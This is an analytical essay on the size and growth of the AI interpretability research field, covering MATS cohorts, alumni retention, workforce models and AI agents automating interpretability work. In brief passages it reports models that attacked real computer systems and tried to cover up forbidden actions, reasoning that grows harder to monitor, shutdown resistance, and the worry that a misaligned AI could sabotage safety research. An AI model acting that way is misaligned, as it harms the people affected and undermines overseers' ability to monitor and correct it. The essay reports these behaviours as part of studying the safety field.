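BlackboxNLP's 2025 proceedings give some idea of both values. The 28 full papers list 109 names, or 3.9 per paper. Those names belong to 107 people, because only two people were on more than one paper, so *r* is 1.02. It must be higher for the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, because the workshop had many more papers and a professor with ten students in the field could be on most of theirs. Within a single team *r* can exceed 2, as it did in Anthropic's nine short posts from April 2024. The number of authors per paper also varies a lot. One paper on ICML's 2025 list, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability,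 has 23 presenters.

| Submissions per person (*r*) | 3 authors per paper | 4 authors per paper | 5 authors per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1,840 | 2,390 | 2,950 |
| 1.5 | 1,350 | 1,750 | 2,160 |
| 2 | 1,010 | 1,320 | 1,620 |

The highest estimate in the table is almost three times the lowest, though none is unreasonable. The most likely number seems to be near the middle, between 1,300 and 2,400 people.

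Most of these authors don't work on interpretability full-time. A first author may have spent six months on a paper, while the fifth author may have joined two meetings. If there were 1,750 authors, and the 700 first authors spent half the year on interpretability and everyone else spent a tenth of it, the total would be 455 full-time equivalents. With the lowest number of authors and half as much time from each, the total would be 190. With the highest number, and three-quarters of a year from first authors and a fifth from the others, it would be about 975.

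The middle figure falls inside the range of 384 to 934 FTEs that Arb's 2025 entries add up to. This is weak support for Arb's number, because slightly different guesses about people's time would have put the result well outside the range. The two estimates also cover different groups. Arb tried to include company researchers and people who work on steering or data attribution, many of whom wouldn't have submitted to this workshop. Some people who did submit may have written one paper with a chatbot and may never write another.

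The organisers could replace most of these assumptions with facts, because the submission system holds every author's name. Counting the different names in each edition, and how many appear in more than one, would show how many people submit and how many return. The organisers have suggested publishing authors' names on all submissions after review, including rejected ones, as ICLR, another large conference, does. They want to discourage people from submitting papers they haven't read, but publishing the names would also let anyone do this count.

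## Fellowships and training programmes

Workshop submissions show how many people try interpretability research, but training programmes are better evidence of how many go on to do it for a living. Programmes record who applied and who got in, and some later ask their alumni where they work. MATS, the largest programme, grew from 31 fellows in summer 2022 to 120 in summer 2026, and about a quarter of its recent places were in interpretability. Most of its alumni seem to work in AI safety. Nobody has published how many stay in interpretability, though any forecast of the field's size depends heavily on that number.

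### From self-study to a mentor

Many newcomers start on their own. Nanda told Wiblin that they should try tiny two-week projects instead of reading 20 papers first, and shouldn't worry about abandoning some of the projects. They can learn the basic methods from the free coding tutorials of ARENA, which also teaches a course in person. Nanda thought good teaching materials were one reason mechanistic interpretability was probably too popular compared with other alignment research. Getting started also takes less computing power than in most machine learning, and many people find the idea of understanding an alien mind romantic.

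The usual next step is a programme that provides a mentor. SPAR is part-time and remote, LASR Labs is in London, and the Anthropic Fellows Program places people with Anthropic's researchers. MATS fellows work full-time for 10 to 12 weeks and receive a stipend and free housing. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, MATS co-executive director Ryan Kidd said that the median fellow is 27, about 20% have no bachelor's degree yet, and about 15% already have a PhD. He encouraged applicants to do other programmes first, because experience with similar research strengthens an application.

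### MATS cohorts since 2021

MATS began with a pilot in the winter of 2021–22. Kidd took part and remembers about five people doing the research, all of them nominated from an introductory course. For the later cohorts, most of the sizes below come from MATS's *Summer 2022*, *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026* pages and its reports on other rounds. The application counts come from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*

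| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Completed applications | Fellows per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2021–22 (pilot) | about 5 | | none | |
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | | |
| Winter 2022–23 and Summer 2023 | about 114 together | | | |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | | |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 | 1,184 | 7.6 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | | 878 | 8.8 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1,454 | 6.7 |
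| Winter 2025–26 | about 65 | | 1,296 | 5.0 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 2,210 | 5.4 |

Two of the rows are calculated from totals. A 2024 conference agenda, copied on Longterm Wiki, gives a total of 213 scholars for the first five programmes. Subtracting the cohorts with known figures leaves 114 for the other two combined. MATS's running total rose from 446 fellows before the Winter 2025–26 cohort to over 630 in August 2026, according to MATS (2026). Subtracting the 120 fellows in the summer 2026 cohort from that increase leaves about 65 for the winter cohort.

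MATS summer cohorts grew by 40% a year between 2022 and 2026, but by only 15% a year after 2024. Annual intake will probably grow faster than that for a while, because MATS has moved from two cohorts a year to three. The first autumn cohort ran from September to December 2026 (MATS, 2026). Yearly totals could therefore overstate the growth in interest.

### Applications and acceptance rates

Applications to the summer cohorts grew by 37% a year between 2024 and 2026. That is less than half the 80% in Kidd's earlier essay, and slightly below the 40–70% he gave in the January interview. In the interview he put the field's growth at 25% a year, citing McAleese's count.

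MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* describes selection for the Summer 2026 cohort. After removing duplicates, MATS had 2,203 applicants. A language model screened out about a tenth of them, and MATS cut the rest to 804 using scores assigned with a language model's help. They then applied to particular mentors, who ranked 189 of them. MATS made 126 offers, or 5.7% of applicants. In a comment written before MATS published its 2024 alumni survey, Kidd put MATS's acceptance rate at about 15%. He thought the Anthropic Fellows Program accepted about 2%.

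These rates don't show how many applicants could do the work. Kidd wrote in the same comment that many of the people MATS rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers. The selection is also noisy. In an internal analysis by MATS (2026), the information in an application explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows, depending on the cohort.

Applications can't be added up across years to count people, because some people apply more than once. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the Summer 2026 applicants, or 26%, had applied before, so about 1,630 people were applying for the first time.

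### Has interpretability's share fallen?

After the Winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS planned to shift its research away from "such a large interpretability dominance". The share seems to have fallen after that, and then to have stayed at about a quarter:

- **Winter 2024–25:** 24 of the roughly 86 people who applied to be MATS mentors worked on interpretability, or 28%.
- **January 2026:** Kidd put interpretability at 26% of the current programme. Evaluations, which test what models can do, had 27%, and work on overseeing and controlling models had 18%.
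- **Summer 2026:** 8 of the 34 research groups, or "streams", in the main empirical track were about interpretability, or 24%. This comes from MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, which leaves out Nanda's stream.

These percentages measure different things, so the small decline from 28% to 24% may not be real. A smaller share also doesn't necessarily mean fewer people. If "dominance" meant that half of the 63 scholars in Winter 2023–24 worked on interpretability, that was about 32 people. A quarter of the 120 fellows in Summer 2026 is 30. The number of interpretability places per cohort may therefore have barely changed while the programme nearly doubled.

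The decline wasn't due to a lack of applicants. Of the 804 people who reached the last stage in Summer 2026, 604 applied to at least one interpretability stream. Those streams ranked 41 of them, or 6.8%, compared with 8.6% for evaluation streams and 9.4% for oversight and control. A committee of 20 to 40 senior researchers and other experts mainly decides the balance between subjects by rating the people who apply to be mentors. The share of interpretability fellows is therefore better evidence of what the committee values than of what newcomers want to work on. That share may fall further because the autumn cohort added tracks in biosecurity and in founding organisations.

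### Neel Nanda's stream

If a third of MATS's first 446 fellows worked on interpretability, that would be about 150 people, and Nanda's roughly 50 mentees would make up about one in three of them. The number of newcomers who enter the field through MATS depends a good deal on how much time he has to mentor.

Neel Nanda runs his own selection alongside MATS's. Applicants spend about ten hours on a small research project, with AI tools if they like, and write up the results. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open*, he told them that the ideal application "teaches me something new". They don't need experience of interpretability or a strong background in mathematics, according to his entry in MATS's *AI Interpretability*. The other interpretability streams seem to give mathematics more weight. In MATS's analysis of those streams, an applicant whose mathematics score was one standard deviation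 higher had about three times the odds of being ranked, with the other scores held equal.

The people Nanda picks go through a training phase before starting a full project. He warned in his entry that fewer than half would reach the research phase, so a count of his trainees would be more than twice the number of fellows he takes on. The proportion may have been higher in Summer 2026. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* traced 23 of his trainees in that year's applicant pool, and mentors ranked 13 of them.

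MATS's own scoring would have screened out 14 of the 23 before they reached a mentor. Eight of those 14 were ranked, about the same proportion as among the nine who passed. This is at most weak evidence that the scoring misses good interpretability researchers, because the comparison includes few people and the rankings may have come from Nanda himself. If they did, they show only that he liked people he had already chosen and trained.

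Two papers from the Summer 2024 cohort, for example, were about sparse autoencoders. Patrick Leask and Bart Bussmann, with Nanda, developed a version that varies how many features it uses for each piece of text. Adam Karvonen and Can Rager, with Sam Marks and Nanda, built tests of whether sparse autoencoders separate similar concepts well enough to remove one and keep the other. Nanda's team has since turned away from sparse autoencoders, and he mentors so many fellows that when he changes his mind, much of the field's new labour changes direction too.

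MATS reports job outcomes by cohort, not by mentor, so only individual cases show where a particular mentor's participants went on to work. Arthur Conmy took part in MATS, joined Nanda's team at Google DeepMind and became a MATS mentor. His case may not be typical, because MATS's website lists him as a mentor, and its list of mentors leaves out participants who gave up.

### Where MATS alumni work

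MATS has published several figures for how many of its alumni stay in AI safety.

| Source | Alumni covered | Respondents | Response rate | In AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, early to mid-2024 | first four programmes | 72 | 46% | 78% |
| Survey, third quarter of 2025 | all cohorts to Summer 2025 | 123 | not given | "50–80%+" |
| MATS, around January 2026 | all 446 fellows | not a survey figure | | about 80% |
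| MATS, June 2026 | finished before 2025 | not stated | | 80% |
| MATS, late 2026 | finished before 2026 | not stated | | 75% |

The 2024 survey is the most useful because MATS published both the sample size and the response rate. Of the 72 respondents, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. The response rate was 46%, so MATS surveyed about 157 people and 85 didn't answer. The share of all 157 working in AI safety would be 36% if none of those 85 did, and 90% if all of them did. It is probably in the upper half of that range, although people who have left the field have less reason to answer its surveys.

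Only one respondent, or 1.4%, reported working on AI capabilities, meaning research to make models more powerful. MATS first published this figure as 7%, then removed two people who had finished the programme too late to be included and two who had answered after the data were collected. Counting the two late responses would make it 3 out of 74, or 4.1%. A few more replies could change any of these percentages a lot.

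The 2025 survey had more respondents, but it was opt-in, and MATS calls the sample "heavily skewed toward engaged/successful alumni". If MATS invited all 446 fellows, about 28% answered. The results are also inconsistent. The summary puts the share of respondents working at an AI safety organisation at "50–80%+", but in the breakdown by cohort it is between 83% and 100%. All 18 respondents from the most recent cohort are also listed as working at a leading AI company. Perhaps people ticked several boxes, or some answers were misread in the analysis. The survey supports little more than the claim that most of the alumni who replied work in AI safety.

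The later figures cover more people, but MATS doesn't explain how it collected them. In June 2026 it said on the DMANET mailing list (2026) that 80% of those who had finished before 2025 worked in AI safety or security. Its website now gives 75% for everyone who finished before 2026. If both figures are right and no older alumni left the field, only about 65% of the 2025 graduates work in it. Some of the others are probably still studying or looking for a job. Part of the drop may also be because MATS described the work slightly differently for the two figures.

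### Staying in interpretability

These figures all combine people who stayed in interpretability with people who moved to other safety work. Someone who traced circuits during the fellowship and then left interpretability to write tests for dangerous capabilities still counts as a success in every row of the table.

In the free-text answers to the 2024 survey, interest in mechanistic interpretability was common among respondents who planned to continue with research. One respondent was about to join Anthropic to work on "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. Another was considering AI governance. A third had a postdoctoral job on other topics and thought about alignment research in their spare time. MATS didn't count how many answers of each kind there were.

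Some people would be hard to classify even with a full list of jobs. Nina Panickssery took part in MATS in 2023 and then joined Anthropic, where she has worked on pretraining data and some alignment projects. She has also offered to mentor fellows in interpretability. Depending on which of these activities you count, she stayed in interpretability, moved to other safety work or took a general machine learning job.

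As a rough guess, between 39% and 62% of interpretability fellows stay in interpretability. This assumes that 78% of them end up in AI safety, a figure taken from the 2024 survey, and that between half and four-fifths of those stay in interpretability. We have no data for the second assumption.

### A stock-and-flow model

The number of people in a field at one time is a stock, and the numbers entering and leaving each year are flows. If *S* is this year's stock, *d* the share who leave in a year, *E* the number of entrants and *p* the share of entrants who get a post in the field, next year's stock is

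S′ = S × (1 − d) + E × p

McAleese's 122 interpretability FTEs give a starting stock of about 120. For *p*, 50% is near the middle of the guess above.

The number of entrants is harder to estimate. MATS had about 163 fellows across Summer 2025 and Winter 2025–26, and a quarter of that is about 40. If other fellowships, doctoral programmes and direct hiring together bring in as many people as MATS, about 80 people enter the field each year, or about 120 if they bring in twice as many.

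A departure rate of 5% would mean that people rarely leave the field. The higher rate of 20% is close to the 22% of respondents in 2024 who weren't working in AI safety, on average about a year after the programme. It may be too high because some of those people had never had a post to leave, or too low because the survey doesn't count a move from interpretability to other safety work as leaving.

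| Entrants a year | Posts filled | Next year's stock, 5% leave | Next year's stock, 20% leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 134 (+12%) | 116 (−3%) |
| 80 | 40 | 154 (+28%) | 136 (+13%) |
| 120 | 60 | 174 (+45%) | 156 (+30%) |

With 40 entrants, the field grows if 5% of its people leave each year and shrinks slightly if 20% do. The gap between these two cases widens over time. With 80 entrants every year, the field would have 217 people after three years at the lower departure rate and 159 at the higher one. It would eventually level off at *Ep*/*d*, the size at which as many people leave as join. That is 800 people at 5% and 200 at 20%.

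The same model can estimate how many entrants a given growth rate would require. For interpretability to grow at the 21% a year that McAleese estimated for technical AI safety, it would have to fill 120 × (0.21 + *d*) posts in the first year. That is 31 posts if 5% of people leave and 49 if 20% leave. If *p* is 50%, filling them would take 62 or 98 entrants. MATS supplies about 40, so either other routes bring in at least 20 more, or interpretability is growing more slowly than the rest of AI safety, or *p* is higher than 50%.

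Of the four inputs, only the stock has a published estimate for interpretability. MATS's intake is well documented, but nobody has added up the other routes without counting people twice. Nobody has measured *d* or *p* for interpretability.

The formula also assumes that *p* doesn't depend on *E*, which is probably wrong. Kidd said that employers had money and wanted to hire but found few people who met their bar, and that many people who retrain for a while can't get a job. Suppose laboratories will fill 40 interpretability posts next year however many people apply. Then doubling the entrants from 80 to 160 would halve *p* to 25% and leave the stock the same size. More fellowships would help the field grow only if they produced people employers couldn't otherwise have found, or if some fellows started new organisations.

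MATS says that about 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups. Three of the ten interpretability organisations in McAleese's table (Timaeus, Simplex and Decode Research) have MATS alumni among their founders. These three organisations account for 12 of the 122 FTEs.

MATS could measure *d* and *p* without a census. It could take the interpretability fellows from its 2023 and 2024 cohorts, perhaps 100 people, and look up what each was working on one and two years later. Most of that information is public. MATS would also have to look for the people who didn't answer its surveys, because they are the most likely to have left.

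### Why cohort sizes mislead

Adding up cohort sizes is an unreliable way to count the people who have joined the field. The MATS cohort sizes in the table add up to about 478 up to Summer 2025, but MATS's own total for that period was 446. The extra 32 may come from people who took part twice, dropped out or did only a training phase. Kidd excluded another 200 to 300 people who had done only training programmes that MATS helped to run. Including them would raise the total by about half.

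Adding up participants across programmes makes the overcounting worse, because people move from one programme to another. Someone might study with ARENA in the spring, do a part-time SPAR project in the autumn and start at MATS the next summer. All three programmes would count that person, but the field would have gained one person at most. Some people also do another programme after MATS. For example, one respondent to the 2024 survey was working on an interpretability project at AI Safety Camp, another mentored programme.

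A fellow may also be included in another count. Doctoral students often return to their university after a fellowship, and one survey respondent was turning an idea from MATS into a PhD project. If a count of university researchers includes that student, adding the fellowship would count the same person twice. Workshop submissions also include fellows' papers.

Fellowships are also short, so a count of fellows overstates the full-time workforce. Kidd said that about 75% of fellows continue into an extension, usually of six months, after the three-month programme. The average fellow therefore works for about 3 + 0.75 × 6 = 7.5 months. On that basis, the 40 or so interpretability fellows from two recent cohorts contribute about 25 person-years of work, spread over more than a year. The distinction between trainee and researcher is also becoming less clear. In August 2026 MATS announced a residency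 of 6 to 24 months for people with their own research agendas, and a two-year residency is effectively a research job.

The number of fellows depends on funding and mentors as well as interest. MATS wanted more than 77 scholars for Winter 2024–25 but couldn't bring in as many mentors and scholars as it had hoped. The number of fellows per mentor has fallen from more than four in 2022 to 1.2 in 2026, so the number of mentors had to grow much faster than the number of fellows, and the shortage of mentors limits what the field can produce. A large grant or a few willing mentors could double an interpretability cohort even in a year when employers created no new jobs.

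## What growth in numbers means for research capacity

Twice as many interpretability researchers will probably produce less than twice as much research, because some will duplicate each other's work and many will need help from the same few mentors. Nobody knows how large the shortfall is, because nobody has measured the field's output well enough to compare it with its staff. AI agents make the comparison harder because they can now run interpretability experiments with little human help, so two teams of the same size may get very different amounts of research done.

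### The idea production function

Economists who study growth relate the number of researchers to the flow of new ideas with a formula called the idea production function. A simple version is

Q = a × L^λ

*Q* is the amount of useful research a field produces in a year, *L* is the number of researchers, and *a* is how productive they are. Each newcomer adds as much as the average researcher if the exponent λ (lambda) is 1, and less if λ is below 1. Newcomers might add less because, for instance, three teams race to the same result when only one was needed. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect.

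Doubling the number of researchers multiplies output by 2^λ. The last two columns of the table are based on an assumed staff growth rate of 21% a year, McAleese's estimate for technical AI safety.

| λ | Output after doubling the staff | Yearly growth in output | Years for output to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 times | 21% | 3.6 |
| 0.75 | 1.68 times | 15% | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 10% | 7.3 |

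If a field's output grows with the square root of its number of researchers (λ = 0.5), it needs four times as many people to double its output, and the 500th researcher adds about a seventh as much as the 10th.

There seems to be no estimate of λ for interpretability. Counting papers per researcher wouldn't provide one, since AI has made papers much easier to write, and papers differ in how much they add. A count could include three papers that together may amount to one contribution. For example, Nanda told Wiblin that one of his papers needed two follow-ups to correct its errors, and that he still wasn't entirely sure he believed the last one.

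The loss from duplication also depends on how people are spread across problems. Suppose λ is 0.5 within each method and *a* is 1. A hundred people working on one method produce 10 units of research a year. If they split evenly among four equally promising methods, each group of 25 produces 5 units, for a total of 20. With *k* such methods the formula becomes

Q = a × k^(1−λ) × L^λ

If the number of worthwhile methods doubles along with the number of researchers, output doubles too, whatever the value of λ. In practice, some methods are more promising than others, and people can't always tell in advance which ones. Still, moving people between problems could in principle raise output as much as several years of hiring.

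### Do ideas get harder to find?

Output per researcher can also fall because people make the easy discoveries first. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured research productivity, defined as the rate of improvement divided by the number of researchers, in several industries and in the US economy as a whole. Computer chips kept doubling in density about every two years, but that pace eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen 41-fold, or by more than 5% a year.

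The 41-fold fall in output per person already includes any duplication, because the calculation divides by the number of people. If λ were 0.5, a 23-fold increase in researchers would by itself cut output per person by a factor of √23, or about 4.8. Something else would have to explain the remaining factor of 8.5. Assuming λ = 0.5 for interpretability and then subtracting another 5% a year for ideas getting harder to find would therefore count duplication twice.

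It isn't clear that Bloom and colleagues' result applies to a field as young as interpretability. They measured decades of change in industries with a definite quantity to improve, such as chip density, and interpretability has no equivalent. In a new field, one good result can also create work for many people. Sparse autoencoders, for example, gave researchers millions of features to study. Output per researcher may well rise for a while after an advance like that.

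If productivity fell by 5% a year, 21% more staff would still produce about 15% more research. Productivity could fall faster, though, because a fast-growing field may also use up its easy ideas quickly. The US figures are a good reason not to assume constant output per person, but we can't derive a replacement number from them.

Interpretability researchers also have a problem that chip designers didn't have, because the models they study keep changing. Wiblin suggested to Nanda that researchers might learn to detect deception in old models just as companies replaced them with very different ones. Nanda agreed that safety would be difficult if AI began to improve itself, but didn't expect interpretability to fare worse than other safety research.

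There are already examples of the problem. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A team that had learned to understand models by reading their reasoning would have to develop other methods just to understand the new models as well as it understood the old ones.

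### Understaffed or full?

Amodei argues for more researchers because he thinks interpretability may not advance quickly enough. In a 2025 essay, he said he would bet strongly that the field, on its current course, would be able to diagnose problems reliably even in very advanced AI within five to ten years. But he thought AI systems equivalent to a country of geniuses might arrive in 2026 or 2027, in which case the science would come too late unless it sped up. He set Anthropic the goal that by 2027 interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems".

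Amodei didn't estimate how many researchers the speed-up would take, but the production function gives a rough idea. The essay appeared in April 2025, about 2.7 years before the end of 2027. Fitting five to ten years of progress into that time would mean working 1.9 to 3.7 times as fast as Amodei expected. The field would need 1.9 to 3.7 times as many people if λ is 1, or 3.4 to 14 times as many if λ is 0.5, and in either case they would all have to start at once. The goal for 2027 may be easier than the full diagnostic tool he expected in five to ten years, so the upper end is probably too high. Even the lower end is far more than a field growing at 21% a year could hire in time.

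Gavin took the opposite view in the 2023 shallow review, writing with "low confidence" that mechanistic interpretability probably already had enough people. He accepted that it was an excellent way into the field, with plenty of ready-made projects for newcomers. The review's largest interpretability entry had about 80 FTEs. If 80 was enough, the several hundred that Arb's 2025 estimates suggest would be more than enough.

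The two views conflict less than they seem to. Amodei compared the number of researchers with the size of the task, while Gavin asked how to divide a small number of safety researchers among many agendas. Nanda agrees with parts of both. He told Wiblin that a much larger part of the AI field should work on safety, including interpretability, but that someone with no preference should probably choose a more neglected kind of safety research. He added that people are less interchangeable than such advice assumes. He thought he would be much less effective in another subfield, even setting aside the knowledge he has built up in interpretability.

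In a discussion of a MATS study on whom safety teams wanted to hire, one reader made a more specific argument for saturation. The reader suggested that a hundred people working on interpretability would already be doing most of the easiest work, so additional people doing the same kind of work would add less and less. The reader thought adding them might still be worthwhile if powerful AI was coming soon, because getting results quickly would then matter more than getting them efficiently.

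One of the MATS researchers behind the study replied that they had considered diminishing returns, but that the teams they interviewed had far more experiments to run than people to run them. Teams typically asked for 50 more "iterators", who run and refine experiments, 10 "amplifiers" to manage them, and one or two "connectors", who link experiments to new theory. The researcher thought that many agendas could each use more than a hundred iterators if there were enough managers and, to a lesser extent, enough money. The researcher suggested that returns would fall off at a number a few orders of magnitude higher than the reader's figure of one hundred.

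The list of requests is evidence that teams could use more staff, but it doesn't show how much each new person would add. A research leader with a long list of experiments may have put the best ones at the top, so later hires may work on less valuable ones. "A few orders of magnitude" above a hundred would also mean at least tens of thousands of people, which is hard to take literally when managers are already scarce, according to the same reply. The more useful claim in the reply is that five iterators, one amplifier and one connector would achieve more together than 30 iterators. If so, hiring for the missing roles could raise output much more than the headcount would suggest.

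A more basic disagreement is over what counts as output. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a debate between safety researchers from the time of GPT-4, includes a sceptic who thought the field deserved some resources but wasn't yet useful. The sceptic argued that a version of GPT-4 that kept less than about 98% of its performance, measured against a very simple text predictor, would be no better than GPT-3.5. An explanation covering 90% of GPT-4's performance could therefore leave out everything that made it more dangerous than GPT-3.5.

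The sceptic's rough threshold for explaining large models was 99%. One of the best explanations at the time accounted for 77% of what a single component of a small model did, or 30–40% under a stricter description. Another participant doubted that safety required anywhere near 99%, because the important differences between models might lie in a few places that researchers could study directly.

If the sceptic is right, output measured in papers or explained behaviour could double without making any model safer, because the benefit would come only when understanding was nearly complete. On the other participant's view, safety is more likely to improve gradually as output grows. Much of the work Google DeepMind now calls pragmatic is meant to avoid this question by testing each method on a concrete task, where researchers can see whether partial understanding helps.

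### Mentors, computing power and access

A shortage of experienced supervisors may limit the field more than a shortage of newcomers. The teams typically ask for 50 iterators and 10 amplifiers, or one manager for every five researchers. At that ratio, a team that hired all 50 researchers but only four managers could properly supervise only 20 of them. The other 30 would add to the headcount but contribute much less than the production function implies.

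Fast growth makes this worse. If the field grows 21% a year, 17% of its researchers are new each year if nobody leaves, and 34% are new if a fifth leave each year and newcomers replace them. Researchers need several years of experience before they can mentor others, so the number of mentors grows slowly even when funding increases quickly.

Computing power is less of an obstacle, as Nanda and Amodei both point out, because most projects start with a model someone else has trained. The exception is building new tools for large models. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, Nanda's team used 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computing power as training GPT-3 took to make sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. But a team needs to train such a tool only once, and if it releases the result, hundreds of others can use it without much computing power. Outside researchers can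 then get a lot done, though mostly with whatever tools a large company chose to build.

Access to models is a harder limit, because outsiders can only study the internals of models whose weights are public. These models are enough for many questions. Nanda said that anyone with a good open model could do the kind of work his team did on shutdown resistance.

Growth in the number of researchers isn't enough for the investigations that Anthropic's team now does. Lindsey describes a growing need to find out why Claude attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" at the time. Even a hundred university researchers couldn't do that work without Anthropic's help.

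Anthropic plans to relax this limit for outside evaluators. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it says it will give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. But the evaluators' job will be to verify safety practices and report incidents, so most academic interpretability researchers will probably still work on open models.

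### The retreat from sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders show what can happen when many people in a small field choose the same method. The field had put more effort into them than into any other method, and Google DeepMind's team had worked on them extensively. When the team tested them on practical tasks, simple probes were better at detecting harmful prompts and needed little enough compute to run on every request. Sparse autoencoders also tended to produce strange features, such as one for words that start with E but aren't "elephant". After these results, the team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders in 2025.

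Sparse autoencoders did have some success. In Anthropic's exercise in finding a model's hidden goal, teams that used them won. Nanda's explanation is that they help when researchers don't know what they are looking for, but that a probe is better when they do. Other researchers also kept working on the method after Google DeepMind changed direction. Months later, in December 2025, Arb still estimated that 50–100 full-time equivalents were working on sparse coding.

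A change like this can alter a field's capacity even if its headcount stays the same. If 60 of 100 researchers work on one method, and it turns out to be half as useful as everyone thought, the field's useful output is 30% lower than expected. Some of the loss is temporary, because people who learned to study activations with sparse autoencoders can apply much of what they know to probes. But the field also loses whatever those people would have found if more of them had worked on something else.

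Concentration on a few approaches is hard to avoid when newcomers learn from the same tutorials and mentors. Nanda told Wiblin that he would like the field to use a wider range of approaches, and that some people were still doing work that had been popular three years earlier, such as explaining how small models learn simple algorithms. He had also become less confident in his ability to predict which approach would work.

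A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin as examples. This is a fair argument for letting some people pursue research with no obvious use, but a weak one for having a large part of the field do so.

In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) recommended choosing an objective task that stands in for a real safety goal and measuring progress on it. His example was Anthropic's work on test awareness, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. When a task has a clear score, researchers find out sooner that a method is failing. AI agents also do best on tasks of this kind.

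### AI agents doing interpretability research

By 2026, researchers had built agents for several interpretability tasks. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that explains features and searches for new ones. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tests an agent on explaining circuits, including a circuit that does mental arithmetic.

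*Mechanist* (2026) automates more of the process. One of its agents proposes hypotheses, and another designs and runs an experiment to test each one, using a library of 32 interpretability methods. The system records its findings and open questions so that it doesn't repeat itself. People can set the goal at the start and intervene between rounds.

The clearest measurement comes from *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), which gave ten AI agents a task that interpretability researchers do by hand. Each agent had to search 131,072 features in a Gemma model for the one that best represented a given concept, such as Portuguese text. It wrote its own test sentences, measured which features they activated, and used the results to narrow down the candidates. A good feature for Portuguese text would respond to Portuguese but not to an English sentence about Portuguese. Tan and colleagues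 ran each agent three times on each of the 20 tasks and compared its choices with features that experts had selected.

| What the test measured | Best agent | Expert choice |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly the feature responds, compared with other features | 75.4 | 100 |
| How well it separates the concept from similar text | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| How well it steers the model towards the concept | 31.5 | 57.8 |
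| Overall (average of the three) | 65.8 | 85.6 |

A different agent came first on each of the three measures, and the overall score is the best single agent's score. The agents were almost as good as experts at finding a feature that detects a concept, but only about half as good at finding one that steers the model. They often designed sensible experiments and then misread the results.

The low steering score is partly due to the rules of the test. The agents could measure activations, but they had no tool for trying out steering before they submitted an answer, as a human researcher normally would. Agents that did well also tended to rank highly on general tests of AI ability, so newer models would probably score higher. Even so, choosing a feature from an existing list is a small part of research. The agents didn't have to decide which concept was worth studying, or notice that sparse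 autoencoders were the wrong tool.

It is also unclear how much the field's own tools help the agents. Barez and colleagues report that current mechanistic tools, such as activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations), give agents no clear advantage. Some agents study a model only through its behaviour. If that keeps working as well as using mechanistic tools, a growing share of interpretability research may no longer be mechanistic, even if the people directing it still call themselves mechanistic researchers.

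Agents have done better in a related area of safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, and tested each one in about half an hour on a single chip. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve the results.

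Eight hours is a short time for a person to develop a new training method, so the comparison favours the agents somewhat. More importantly, the agents could use public benchmarks to check whether each attempt had worked. Interpretability researchers often can't score an explanation of a model's behaviour in the same way. Nanda put interpretability in the middle for how easily work can be checked, since it produces experimental results but needs judgement to interpret them. He also worried that a misaligned AI could sabotage safety research, which would be harder to notice where the work depends on judgement.

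### Staff growth and AI time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate. It measures a task's length by how long the task takes a skilled person. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. McAleese's doubling time for technical AI safety staff is 3.6 years. At these rates, staff numbers would grow by about a fifth in one year, while time horizons would grow about tenfold.

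A tenfold longer time horizon doesn't mean ten times as much research. METR (2026) describes a time horizon as the amount of human labour that an AI can replace at a 50% success rate. The estimates are imprecise, and the one for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than twenty. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the AI with someone who has little knowledge of the project, such as a new hire. An interpretability researcher who has studied the same model for a year would be faster than a new hire.

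The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the time horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time.

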